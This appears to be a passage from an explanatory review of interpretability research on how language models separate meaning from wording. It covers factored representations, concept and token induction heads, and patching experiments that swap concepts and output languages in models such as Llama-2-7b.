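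The theorem establishes that a direction exists but doesn't identify it. To identify it, Saurez and colleagues propose the Self-Reference Property, which states that a token's own vector points in the direction of its feature. The vector for "France" could then be used to detect France in any sentence. Their proof makes the strong assumption that the token mainly expresses one feature, although the vector for "France" must also carry a spelling and a capital letter. Their tests reduce this problem by using examples that never name their class. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the vector for each class name with the average vector for its examples. In 86 to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, class names were closer to their own examples than to those of other classes.

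Class names also worked as classifiers without any training. The best head in LLaMA3-8B put 84% of animals into the right one of six classes, such as mammals or birds, and 52% of emotional sentences into the right one of six emotions. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 25% and 17%, and the second is no better than guessing. All these figures are biased upward because they come from whichever head did best. The name of a language identified text written in that language well in every model, with 88% accuracy in GPT-2 small. So both what a text is about and how it is written can have stable directions, at least in larger models. These results don't show how those directions relate to one another.

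### Different directions at any angle

Two features that vary independently can't share a single readout direction. If the same number depended only on a word's meaning and also only on its letter case, knowing the meaning would fix the case, which is impossible if "boat", "BOAT", "goat" and "GOAT" all occur. The readout directions must therefore differ, but the theorem allows any angle between them. In the earlier example with meaning along (1, 0) and wording along (0.8, 0.6), the readout vectors are (1, −4/3) for meaning and (0, 5/3) for wording. Both features satisfy the theorem, though their subspaces are only 37 degrees apart. Features with several values can even share a direction, as meaning and wording did when both included plurality.

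Saurez and colleagues write each vector as a multiple of the feature's direction plus a remainder at a right angle to it, but this works for any vector and any direction. The multiple measures the feature alone only if other features contribute nothing along that direction. The paper assumes that features are approximately orthogonal but does not prove it.

Their argument about capacity is more helpful here. A model may have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,000 dimensions in its vectors, so tokens can't all have directions of their own and must be built from shared features. Features that overlap interfere only when both matter in the same context. "Mammal" and "European" rarely do, so they can overlap with little interference. Meaning and wording matter together in almost every context, because almost every word has both. If we extend the argument to them, we should expect unrelated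 meanings to overlap with one another before meaning overlaps with wording.

There is also an argument for right angles in particular. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) asks what a representation must look like for a readout learned from some combinations of properties to work on the others. Suppose "goat" is at (0, 0), switching from goat to boat adds (1, 0), and switching to capitals adds (0.8, 0.6), so the two changes are not at right angles. Then "boat" is at (1, 0), "GOAT" at (0.8, 0.6) and "BOAT" at (1.8, 0.6). We train a linear classifier to tell boats from goats using every word except lowercase "boat". Gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the line halfway between "GOAT" and "BOAT" with first coordinate 1.3. Lowercase "boat"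 has a first coordinate of 1, so the classifier labels it a goat.

If switching to capitals adds (0, 1) instead, the boundary moves to 0.5 and the classifier gets "boat" right. Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for properties with two values. If readouts classify every combination correctly, and their predicted probabilities stay the same whichever suitable training set one uses, then the vectors must be sums of one part per property, and changes in different properties must be orthogonal.

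Real models only partly meet these conditions. Uselis and colleagues examined the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and found that a sum of one component per property explained 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant directions, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between changes in different properties was about 0.1 (0 would be a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models closer to a pure sum also did better on unseen combinations of properties. The theory requires the same probabilities from every suitable training set and keeps the encoder fixed while only the readout learns, whereas a language model learns both together in a single training run. But a language model also has to handle combinations it has rarely seen, which is a reason to expect roughly orthogonal subspaces.

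### Predicting a world made of parts

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, start from what a model has to predict. They treat a sequence of tokens as the output of a process with a hidden state, which changes at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign probabilities to the possible hidden states. This list of probabilities is the predictive vector, and it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. (For some processes, a more general list of numbers plays the same role.) When token x arrives, the observer updates the predictive vector η as follows:

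new η = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a text is about either boats or goats, and is written either in lowercase or in capitals. After a few words, an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that it is about boats and a 30% chance that it is in capitals. If the two are independent, the probabilities of the four combinations are:

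| | Lowercase | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Goats | 0.14 | 0.06 |

A joint representation stores this whole table, which takes three dimensions because the fourth number follows from the other three. A factored representation stores only 0.8 and 0.3, in separate orthogonal subspaces, and multiplication recovers the table.

The difference in dimensions grows quickly with the number of parts. A part with three hidden states needs two dimensions, since the probabilities of the three states add up to 1. Five such parts have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so the joint representation needs 242 dimensions, while the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

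But a factored representation loses correlations, just as the average of "BOAT" and "goat" doesn't show which word was in capitals. Suppose the text is either about boats and in capitals or about goats and in lowercase, with equal probability. When the observer learns that the text is in capitals, the joint representation gives a 100% chance of boats, while the factored one still gives 50%.

Factoring loses nothing if the parts are conditionally independent, which means that each token's matrix is a tensor product of one matrix per part:

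T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ …

The observer can then use the token to update the probabilities for each part separately, so beliefs that start out independent stay independent. The parts may still influence one another, as long as the tokens reveal that influence. For example, a mention of boats could make capitals more likely at the next step, and an observer who has seen the mention can account for this.

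Under Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis, transformers tend to learn factored representations in orthogonal subspaces even when a joint representation would give better predictions.

### Five hidden parts in 433 tokens

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues generated data from five processes running in parallel. Three have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two emit one of four symbols, and no finite set of hidden states can generate either process. The predictive vectors of all five vary in two dimensions. The researchers gave every combination of five symbols its own token, for a total of 3³ × 4² = 432, and added a marker for the start of a sequence. Nothing about a token shows which five symbols it stands for, so a model can discover the parts only from the statistics of the sequences.

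The main model was a transformer with four layers and vectors of 120 numbers. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance in its vectors. After training, it took 11. By the same measure, a factored representation needs 10 dimensions and a joint one needs 135, fewer than its full 242 because some of them vary little. The joint representation doesn't fit in 120 dimensions, so this model alone can't show that training favors factoring. But models with 480 numbers per vector could fit it, and they also ended up close to the factored prediction.

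The researchers found each part's subspace by varying that part's symbols while holding the other four parts fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they overlapped slightly. Shai and colleagues treat a match between these two counts as a sign of orthogonality, but a match would show only that the subspaces are separable, and separable subspaces need not be at right angles. A second measure, which does depend on the angles, is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. It fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of parts, though only in each part's two strongest directions, which are where, according to the theory, the part's predictive vector should vary.

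The separation begins in the token embeddings, before any attention. After training, the embedding matrix had about 12 directions of appreciable strength. Recording each process's symbols separately takes 12 directions, two for each of the three processes with three symbols and three for each of the two processes with four. The untrained matrix had no such structure. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, and each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of those before it. These processes were still conditionally independent, and the model again used about 10 dimensions.

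The strongest evidence that training favors factored representations comes from data they cannot predict optimally. Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one at a fixed probability, testing noise levels up to 50%. A genuine token gives information about all five parts and a random one gives none. Because an observer can't be sure which has arrived, the best beliefs about the parts are correlated. At every noise level, the model's vectors first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to that form. With more noise, they gradually spread into further dimensions, but their final structure still resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

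Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning they tend to find factored solutions first. A more modest explanation is that the separate parts account for most of what is predictable, so gradient descent learns them before the finer correlations. Both explanations fit the early collapse. The 95% threshold can also miss directions that have little variance but carry correlations that affect the predictions.

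Recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, also ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, though the match was less exact than in transformers. A simple recurrent network with vectors of 32 numbers used about 10 dimensions, but one with vectors of 64 numbers used about 16.

### From synthetic parts to meaning and wording

Shai and colleagues think it plausible that large language models also factor their representations, because the number of combinations in natural text is enormous. Whether meaning and wording would be among the factors depends on how independent they are given the text so far.

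Letter case and topic are fairly close to independent, because a headline in capitals can be about almost anything, but a word's spelling is closely tied to its meaning. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "boat" or "goat". Separate probabilities for its meaning and its spelling would lose the information about which goes with which, and so would allow a floating vehicle spelled "goat". This loss may be harmless, because meanings pair with spellings in much the same way in every text, so the model can store the pairing in its weights, and the vocabulary has no token for the impossible combination.

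Pairings of meaning and wording that hold only in one text are harder for the model to handle, because its fixed weights can't contain them in advance. For example, a manual might write one company's products in capitals and a rival's in lowercase. The model could look up the pairing by attending to an earlier product name, or it could use composed features that represent combinations. The noise experiments suggest that dimensions for such combinations might develop later in training than those for the separate parts.

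If this reasoning carries over to natural text, meaning should separate more cleanly from letter case than from spelling. The synthetic results can't settle whether it carries over, because the researchers chose the parts and made them independent. Experiments on syntax and meaning in real models are also relevant to this question.

### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations rather than such orderly structure. In a fractured representation, the network stores the same regularity several times in disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different circumstances. In an entangled one, things that should be independent affect one another. The paper's ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores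 each regularity once and keeps unrelated ones apart.

If this is true of language models, the meaning of "boat" might occupy one set of directions in novels and another in shipping forms. A researcher who looked for a semantic subspace only in novels would miss part of it, and changing the meaning there might also change the wording.

Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. On a website called Picbreeder, people bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and one lineage produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two networks drew practically identical pictures but differed internally. In the bred network, most of the neurons responded symmetrically to the left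 and right of the picture, and changing a single weight could open the mouth wider while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture. The difference persisted when the researchers looked at directions that combine several neurons, so it does not seem to result from examining neurons one at a time.

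This shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structure. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the trained network had only one picture to learn, while the evolved skull descended from images that were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained on many skulls would learn a single representation of symmetry, but they leave the question open. Shai and colleagues' models are closer to that situation, since their training data contained the same parts in many combinations, and ordinary gradient descent gave them a mostly factored representation. Perhaps fracturing is most likely when the data contain few examples where reusing a part would help.

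For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely largely on odd failures as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned a single method of counting or just more special cases, and we can't tell which from its answers. Failures like GPT-3's show that a skill did not transfer between contexts, but they are little help in working out how the vectors are arranged. Kumar and colleagues also cite an analysis of the internals of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules for particular squares instead of general ones. This is more direct evidence of fracturing, though not of meaning and wording sharing a subspace.

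### A transformer that keeps two streams

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, argue that standard transformers mix token identity and position with meaning almost immediately, and that by the third layer the heads that track tokens can no longer be isolated from those that track meaning. To prevent this, their Late Fusion Architecture gives every position two vectors. The first, T, is the token's original embedding and never changes. The second, E, starts at zero and collects everything the layers write.

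The heads use both vectors to compute their attention weights but copy only from T, and the model adds T and E just before the final prediction. Kerce and Fox call this principle architectural stream independence. It guarantees that each word's original embedding remains available in unmixed form. It does not quite separate wording from meaning, because a token's embedding already contains some of its meaning, and E receives copies of other words' embeddings, including information about their spelling.

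The evidence that standard transformers lose this information is weak. Kerce and Fox compared small six-layer models trained on simple children's stories. They used pairs of prompts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and the same text with the nouns swapped, and measured how much each head's attention from the pronoun to the correct noun changed with the order. The highest score in the last layer was 0.276 for the Late Fusion model and 0.058 for the standard one. The researchers interpret the low score as a sign that token and position information has dissolved. But a head that finds the correct noun by its meaning, regardless of position, would also score low. The test doesn't measure whether token identity can still be read from the vectors, so it can't establish that token identity has mixed with meaning.

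Kerce and Fox also suppressed the heads most sensitive to word order and checked whether the remaining attention still favoured the sensible noun over the distractor. The standardised effect was −0.158 for Late Fusion and −0.298 for the standard model, which suggests less damage in the two-stream design. However, the largest effect, −0.672, occurred in a variant with even stricter separation, so more separation did not consistently reduce the damage. Late Fusion's preference for the sensible noun was also tiny to begin with, and it fell by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, so it is hard to claim that the model's handling of meaning stayed intact.

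Freezing the token stream while leaving the rest of the model largely unrestricted raised the validation loss by only 1.6%, from 1.811 for the standard model to 1.840. The full Late Fusion design, which also limits mixing between heads, raised it by about 5%, to 1.906, but this model had 18.5 million parameters instead of 22.2 million, which may account for some of the difference. At this small scale, a transformer can therefore keep every token's original embedding intact and predict almost as well. A standard transformer could do something similar by reserving a subspace for the embeddings, but its architecture doesn't require this.

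## Which attention heads copy meaning and which copy exact wording?

Feucht and colleagues searched four open models, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and found one set of attention heads that copies exact tokens and a largely separate set that copies whole words. In Llama-2-7b, removing either set ruins tasks that the model still does well when only the other set is removed. These results from larger models don't seem to support Kerce and Fox's claim that the heads that track tokens in a standard transformer soon become impossible to isolate from those that track meaning.

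### Copying "waxwing" piece by piece

The head that copies "Potter" after a second "Harry" is an ordinary induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that raises the probability of [B] when [A] occurs again after an earlier [A][B]. If a text has mentioned a waxwing, split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again, the head copies "ax", then copies "wing" after the new "ax".

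This process doesn't use meaning, so it also works on random tokens. It depends on the early heads that record the preceding token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of these heads from Pythia 1B lowered the model's accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after removing other heads. This is weak evidence because the starting accuracy was so low, and in another model, OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same damage.

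Copying one token at a time is little help in translation because the tokens in the two languages may not line up. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "potatoes", which takes two tokens in English, while a French phrase for it takes four. They suspected that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a representation of the whole word that later layers turn into tokens.

The idea comes from the psychology of reading, where a common theory holds that people recognise familiar words whole and sound out unfamiliar ones. Some people with brain injuries lose the ability to sound words out. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", which suggests that a person can still grasp a word's meaning without access to its letters.

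### Looking one token further ahead

To find both kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues used patching. They ran a model on one text, saved the output of a single head, and substituted it into a run on another text. The first text, the clean prompt, had two halves separated by a line break. The first half consisted of random tokens followed by a name several tokens long. The second half repeated the random tokens but stopped after the first token of the name. With "waxwing" as the name and only three random tokens, it would look like this:

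tree of seven w ax wing / tree of seven w

For the corrupted prompt, they replaced every token in the first half, which left no earlier "waxwing" to copy:

lamp if over nine red to / tree of seven w

They then took the head's output at the second "seven" in the clean run, inserted it at the same place in the corrupted run, and measured how much more likely "ax" became after "w".

The test is informative because it patches the head one position early. At "seven", the next token is "w", so that is what an ordinary induction head should copy. If the head's output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably passed on information about the whole word, which later layers can fetch from the position of "seven". The concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names, where c₂ is the second token of a name:

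concept score = average of [P(c₂) with the head patched − P(c₂) without]

The token copying score uses a span of random tokens instead of a name. It measures the first token of the span, r₁, immediately after "seven":

token score = average of [P(r₁) with the head patched − P(r₁) without]

A head could get a high concept score by copying the next few tokens as a list, without treating the name as a unit. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's effect on the second token of a random span. Some heads made that token more likely, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names, so list copying probably doesn't explain the strongest concept heads. Those heads could still be copying the spelling of the whole name rather than its meaning, because the concept score can't distinguish the two.

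Individual heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much as the second-ranked head. The scores are mainly useful for ranking heads, so that researchers can test the top ones as a group.

### Where the heads attend

Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where earlier research found that models gather the meaning of a multi-token word.

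Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head attends to the next token of a repeated random sequence and how much it attends to the last token of an upcoming name. They weighted the attention by the length of the vectors the head copies, because heads often attend to a token from which they copy almost nothing. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation was 0.63 between token copying scores and attention to the next token, and 0.44 between concept copying scores and attention to the end of the name. Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models.

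Squaring the correlations shows that attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in token scores and 19% of the variation in concept scores. Some gap is expected, since a head can attend to the right word and copy nothing useful from it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives an example in which the model has to infer the answer to a question, "Yuki", from a mention of the Eiffel Tower. One head attends strongly to "Eiffel Tower", but its output is at a right angle to the direction for "Yuki". The paper also notes that a common method for finding retrieval heads counts a head only if it attends to the same token the model then produces, which excludes heads that retrieve by meaning.

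The two rankings had few top heads in common. Concept and token scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. But some heads behaved like both types. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b (layer 11, head 2) had the third-highest token score, yet it also attended to the ends of words. Head 13.23, a concept head, had a next-token attention score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a concept.

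### What the model loses without them

In their main experiment, Feucht and colleagues removed the top heads in each ranking by fixing their outputs at their average over 1,024 ordinary documents, then tested the models on list tasks. In the translation task, the prompt was a numbered list of ten foreign words, followed by English translations of the first nine. The researchers checked whether the model got the first token of the tenth translation right, and they excluded word pairs that start with the same token. In other versions, the second list contained synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, and one version used random tokens in both lists. Each task had 1,024 prompts.

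In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Without top concept heads | Without top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Putting words in capitals | Little change | Little change |

Each set of heads serves as a control for the other. If removing heads only weakened the model in general, performance on the more fragile tasks would drop in both columns. The model can still copy English words when either set is removed, because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. The same is true of capitals.

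When heads are removed, a task that survives is weaker evidence than one that fails, because other heads may take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from various models destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from repeated text. So even if translation survives the removal of the top token heads, lower-ranked token heads may still contribute to it.

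The model may also still represent the word but have lost the information about what to do with it. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Removing function vector heads also damages translation. Feucht and colleagues separated the two roles by patching between translation prompts. Patching concept heads changed which word the model produced, while patching function vector heads could change the word's language. This is better evidence than the concept score that concept heads carry meaning, because the model produced the patched word in a different language from the one requested in the source prompt.

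When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and prompted it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased instead. It replaced "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" with "have caught myself many times borrowing" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into a single line that does the same thing. These errors resemble those of the patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

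These striking paraphrases are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because the effect was visible at that number without copying breaking down completely. The models did not always preserve meaning. Llama-2-7b's version of the Python code did something different from the original, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of the words in a vocabulary list they were prompted to copy.

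### Differences between models

Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, except that it seemed to use both kinds of head to capitalise words. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens, which suggests more overlap between the two sets of heads. Pythia-6.9b fits the account least well. Removing its token heads also impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, although the model could still copy and capitalise English words.

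Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but they suggest that Pythia's two kinds of copying may not have fully separated yet, because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. If so, concept heads may develop from token heads. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token scores earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) finds that copying also comes before translation when models train on several languages, but this doesn't establish that translation depends on copying.

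A training experiment suggests that concept heads can form even when training does little to encourage exact copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7% of the training data. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. It developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but concept heads still appeared. Its average accuracy at translating words from a few examples was 6.1%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary model. Since the intervention didn't eliminate copying, concept heads may still need some token heads in order to form.

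### Follow-ups in 2026

Several later experiments also separate what a word refers to from its exact tokens. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short texts that mentioned a famous person, then asked for the name. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position producing the answer attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five types of prompt, it often gave a wrong name or none. These results resemble the paraphrasing, but the experiment cut the connection in every head at once, so it doesn't show which heads were responsible.

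*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested whether concept heads depend on heads associated with repetition. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the remaining concept heads in later layers represented the test items about as consistently across two question formats as before (average correlation 0.43, compared with 0.40). This fits the view that the two kinds of copying are fairly independent.

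*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads in Llama-3.1-8B that make a correct translation more likely when the model has read the matching source sentence. The top heads affected translation much more than copying a sentence in the same language, as expected of concept heads. Removing the top ten reduced translation quality about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language, so these heads do more than translate. The researchers did not calculate concept copying scores, so we don't know how many of these heads would count as concept heads.

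*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze et al., 2026) separated meaning from language by giving models example translations that were either accurate but in the wrong languages, or in the right language but unrelated to the source sentence. The researchers then looked for heads whose normal output repaired each kind of damage. In Gemma-3-12B, 13% of the heads in either the top 5% for language or the top 5% for meaning were in both groups. Each group therefore shared about 23% of its members with the other, so the groups are mostly distinct but overlap more than the 5% expected by chance.

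Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, adapted the search to pronouns. In their prompts, a technician is "he", a customer is "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. They treated retrieving the technician's pronoun as concept copying and repeating the latest pronoun as token copying. Removing 11 concept heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo-2-1B and from 80% to 16% in OLMo-2-7B, while removing random heads had little effect. But in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the concept heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

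Token copying was usually spread across more heads. OLMo-2-1B fell from 80% to 44% only after the researchers removed 72 heads, and removing 72 random heads also caused a drop of 22 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which Trinley and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two kinds of copying compete. But their distinction differs from the original one, because both routes copy a single-token pronoun and differ in which earlier pronoun they select. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models link pronouns to people than of whether they copy meaning and spelling separately.

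*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used the original Llama-2-7b induction heads to study sentences that repeat an item in a list of alternatives. The heads responded most strongly to the order of the items when the wording of the second pair of alternatives matched an earlier sentence. This is consistent with the heads matching exact wording, although the study measured only their attention.

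### Do different heads read different subspaces?

Concept heads and token heads could do different jobs even if they read exactly the same directions, because they could attend to different tokens. Suppose a vector has three numbers, for the meaning "bird", the token "w" and the token "wing". At "w", the word can't yet be identified, so the vector is (0, 1, 0). At "wing" it is (1, 0, 1). Take two heads that differ only in where they attend, with the same W_OV matrix, which copies all three numbers. The head that attends to "w" copies (0, 1, 0) and looks like a token head. The head that attends to "wing" copies (1, 0, 1). Only this second head passes on the meaning, so removing it would harm translation.

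Real models may partly work like this. Concept heads attend to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues found earlier that, in the early layers, the last token of a multi-token word loses information about the tokens before it. A head attending to the end of a word can therefore find the word's meaning more easily than its full spelling, whichever directions the head reads.

Single-token words are a better test, because their meaning and their token are at the same position. Feucht and colleagues repeated the ablations on Llama-2-7b with words of one, two and three tokens, using 256 prompts per task. For single-token French words, removing the concept heads did less damage to translation, so token heads may be able to pass on meaning when a word is only one token long. The split was clearer for words of two or three tokens but remained for single-token words, so differences in where the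 heads attend probably don't fully explain it.

Even the remaining difference might not come from separate subspaces. Concept heads tend to be in earlier layers, so they read the vector at a different stage of processing. Two heads in the same layer could also read overlapping directions in different proportions, and removing their outputs would not reveal the overlap. To find out whether the subspaces are separate, researchers have to examine what the heads' OV matrices extract from a vector. In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, a talk about that work, Feucht (2026) recalled having a "whole story" about a semantic subspace, then cast doubt on it because the concept heads' combined matrix is not low-rank.

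## Can a model's meaning be changed without changing its language or text?

Suppose a model is about to write the Chinese word for "lemon". If meaning and language occupy separable parts of its vector, a researcher should be able to replace the meaning while the model is running and get the Chinese word for "book". Researchers have tried several such swaps. Most test whether meaning can be separated from language rather than from spelling, but the two questions are closely related because changing the language usually changes the spelling.

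### Swapping whole vectors

The basic design comes from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a first prompt has the model translate "book" from German into Italian, and a second has it translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers save the vector at the last position of the first prompt after a given layer, insert it at the same point in the second prompt, and check which word the model now favours. The answer depends on the layer:

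| Layer of the swap | Word the model favours |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "book" in Italian |

The last position apparently receives the output language first and the concept later. Before layer 12, the saved vector holds neither in a form that affects the answer, so later layers get both from the second prompt. From layer 12, the vector specifies Italian, but the heads that retrieve the word act in later layers, so they retrieve "lemon" from the second prompt. After layer 16, the vector contains both the language and the concept.

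The table has no entry for "book" in Chinese. Swapping the whole vector is unlikely to produce one, because by the time the vector contains the concept, it also contains the language. Dumas and colleagues got closer by averaging the vectors for one word in several languages, such as "Buch", "libro" and "book", and inserting the average into a new prompt. The model could then express the concept in yet another language, for example as the Chinese 书. Averaging tends to cancel whatever differs between the languages and keep what they share. Words in related languages often share letters as well as a meaning, but copying those letters would not produce a Chinese character.

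### Moving only what the concept heads write

Feucht and colleagues repeated the translation test with the outputs of the concept heads, which they had already identified by their effect on the later tokens of a word. The procedure in Llama-2-7b was as follows:

1. The source prompt gives five Spanish words with their Italian translations, then a sixth Spanish word, such as "niño" ("child").
2. The base prompt gives five Japanese words with their Chinese translations, then a different word in Japanese.
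3. The researchers run the model on the source prompt and save what the top 80 concept heads write at the last position.
4. They run the model on the base prompt and replace the outputs of those 80 heads at its last position with the saved ones. The rest of the network runs as usual.
5. The model generates ten tokens, and the researchers repeat the replacement for each one.

The model then outputs 孩子, Chinese for "child". This output combines the source prompt's concept with the base prompt's language, which the whole-vector swap did not do.

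The researchers tried replacing different numbers of heads, and the swap worked best with about 80, or 8% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b. Removing about that many concept heads also best separated translation from the copying of random tokens. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and with two other sets of languages, though the success rate varied. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one. A fair ceiling for the success rate is the model's normal accuracy at producing the same words in Chinese, because even a perfect swap can't supply a word the model doesn't know.

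What makes this result relevant to subspaces is that the heads all add to the same vector. After the swap, the vector at the last position is roughly

"child" (from the 80 heads) + "answer in Chinese" (from other components) + everything else

and the later layers have to make use of both parts. If the two contributions were hopelessly mixed, the model should produce the wrong concept or the wrong language. This is evidence about how the model itself uses the vector, which a probe can't provide.

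Feucht and colleagues conclude that concept heads carry word meanings that are independent of language. The swap alone doesn't establish this, because the heads might write something specific to the Spanish word "niño", which later layers then translate into Chinese because the rest of the vector specifies Chinese. The averaging experiment makes that explanation less likely, since the average doesn't belong to any single language. A more direct test would compare what the concept heads write for "niño" with what they write for "child" or the Japanese equivalent.

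### Changing the language and keeping the concept

The same experimental design can also change the output language while keeping the meaning. In a translation prompt, the task that function vector heads encode includes the output language. Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of these heads from French–English prompts into 128 German–Russian ones. Llama-2-7b then tended to translate the German word into English instead of Russian.

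The language swap was less dependable, which weakens the evidence for a clean separation. When the researchers moved function vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one, the output did not switch to Italian. The switch to English is also the easiest to get by accident, because Llama-2-7b learned mostly from English text and might fall back on English whenever something disrupts the instruction to write Russian. Replacing the heads' outputs with their average over unrelated text would test this. Feucht and colleagues also observe that moving function vector heads worked best in the set of languages where moving concept heads worked worst.

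The top concept head in both Llama models is also the top function vector head, so moving the 80 concept heads also moves some information about the task. The model still answers in Chinese, presumably because other heads supply enough information about the language to outweigh what was moved. Since a single head can write to more than one subspace, the lists of concept heads and function vector heads do not define two separate subspaces.

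A similar experiment moves a task between prompts that describe it differently. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose outputs match vocabulary words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one such head produces words like "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after the list "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, 73% of the heads they found for a task when the prompt gave instructions were also found when it gave examples.

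Yang and colleagues then averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts to remove information about any particular answer, and inserted scaled copies into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering about 10% to 90% of the model's performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to represent a task in much the same way however the prompt is worded. But the head that produces "cities" produces words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker, which is another reason not to equate a head with one kind of information.

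### Different positions, different layers or different directions?

Concept heads and function vector heads might have different jobs just because they attend to different places, as with concept heads and token heads. Information about the output language has to come from the examples, not the word to translate, so the two kinds of head could copy different information even if each copied everything at the positions it attends to.

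This explains how the heads pick up different information, but not how later layers tell it apart. In the translation test, both sets of heads write to the last position, so their outputs end up in the same vector. Timing might help, because the output language seems to arrive before the concept. But what a head writes at layer 12 stays in the residual stream at layer 17 unless another layer has cancelled it. The language and the concept therefore still need different directions, unless the model erases or re-encodes the language before the concept arrives.

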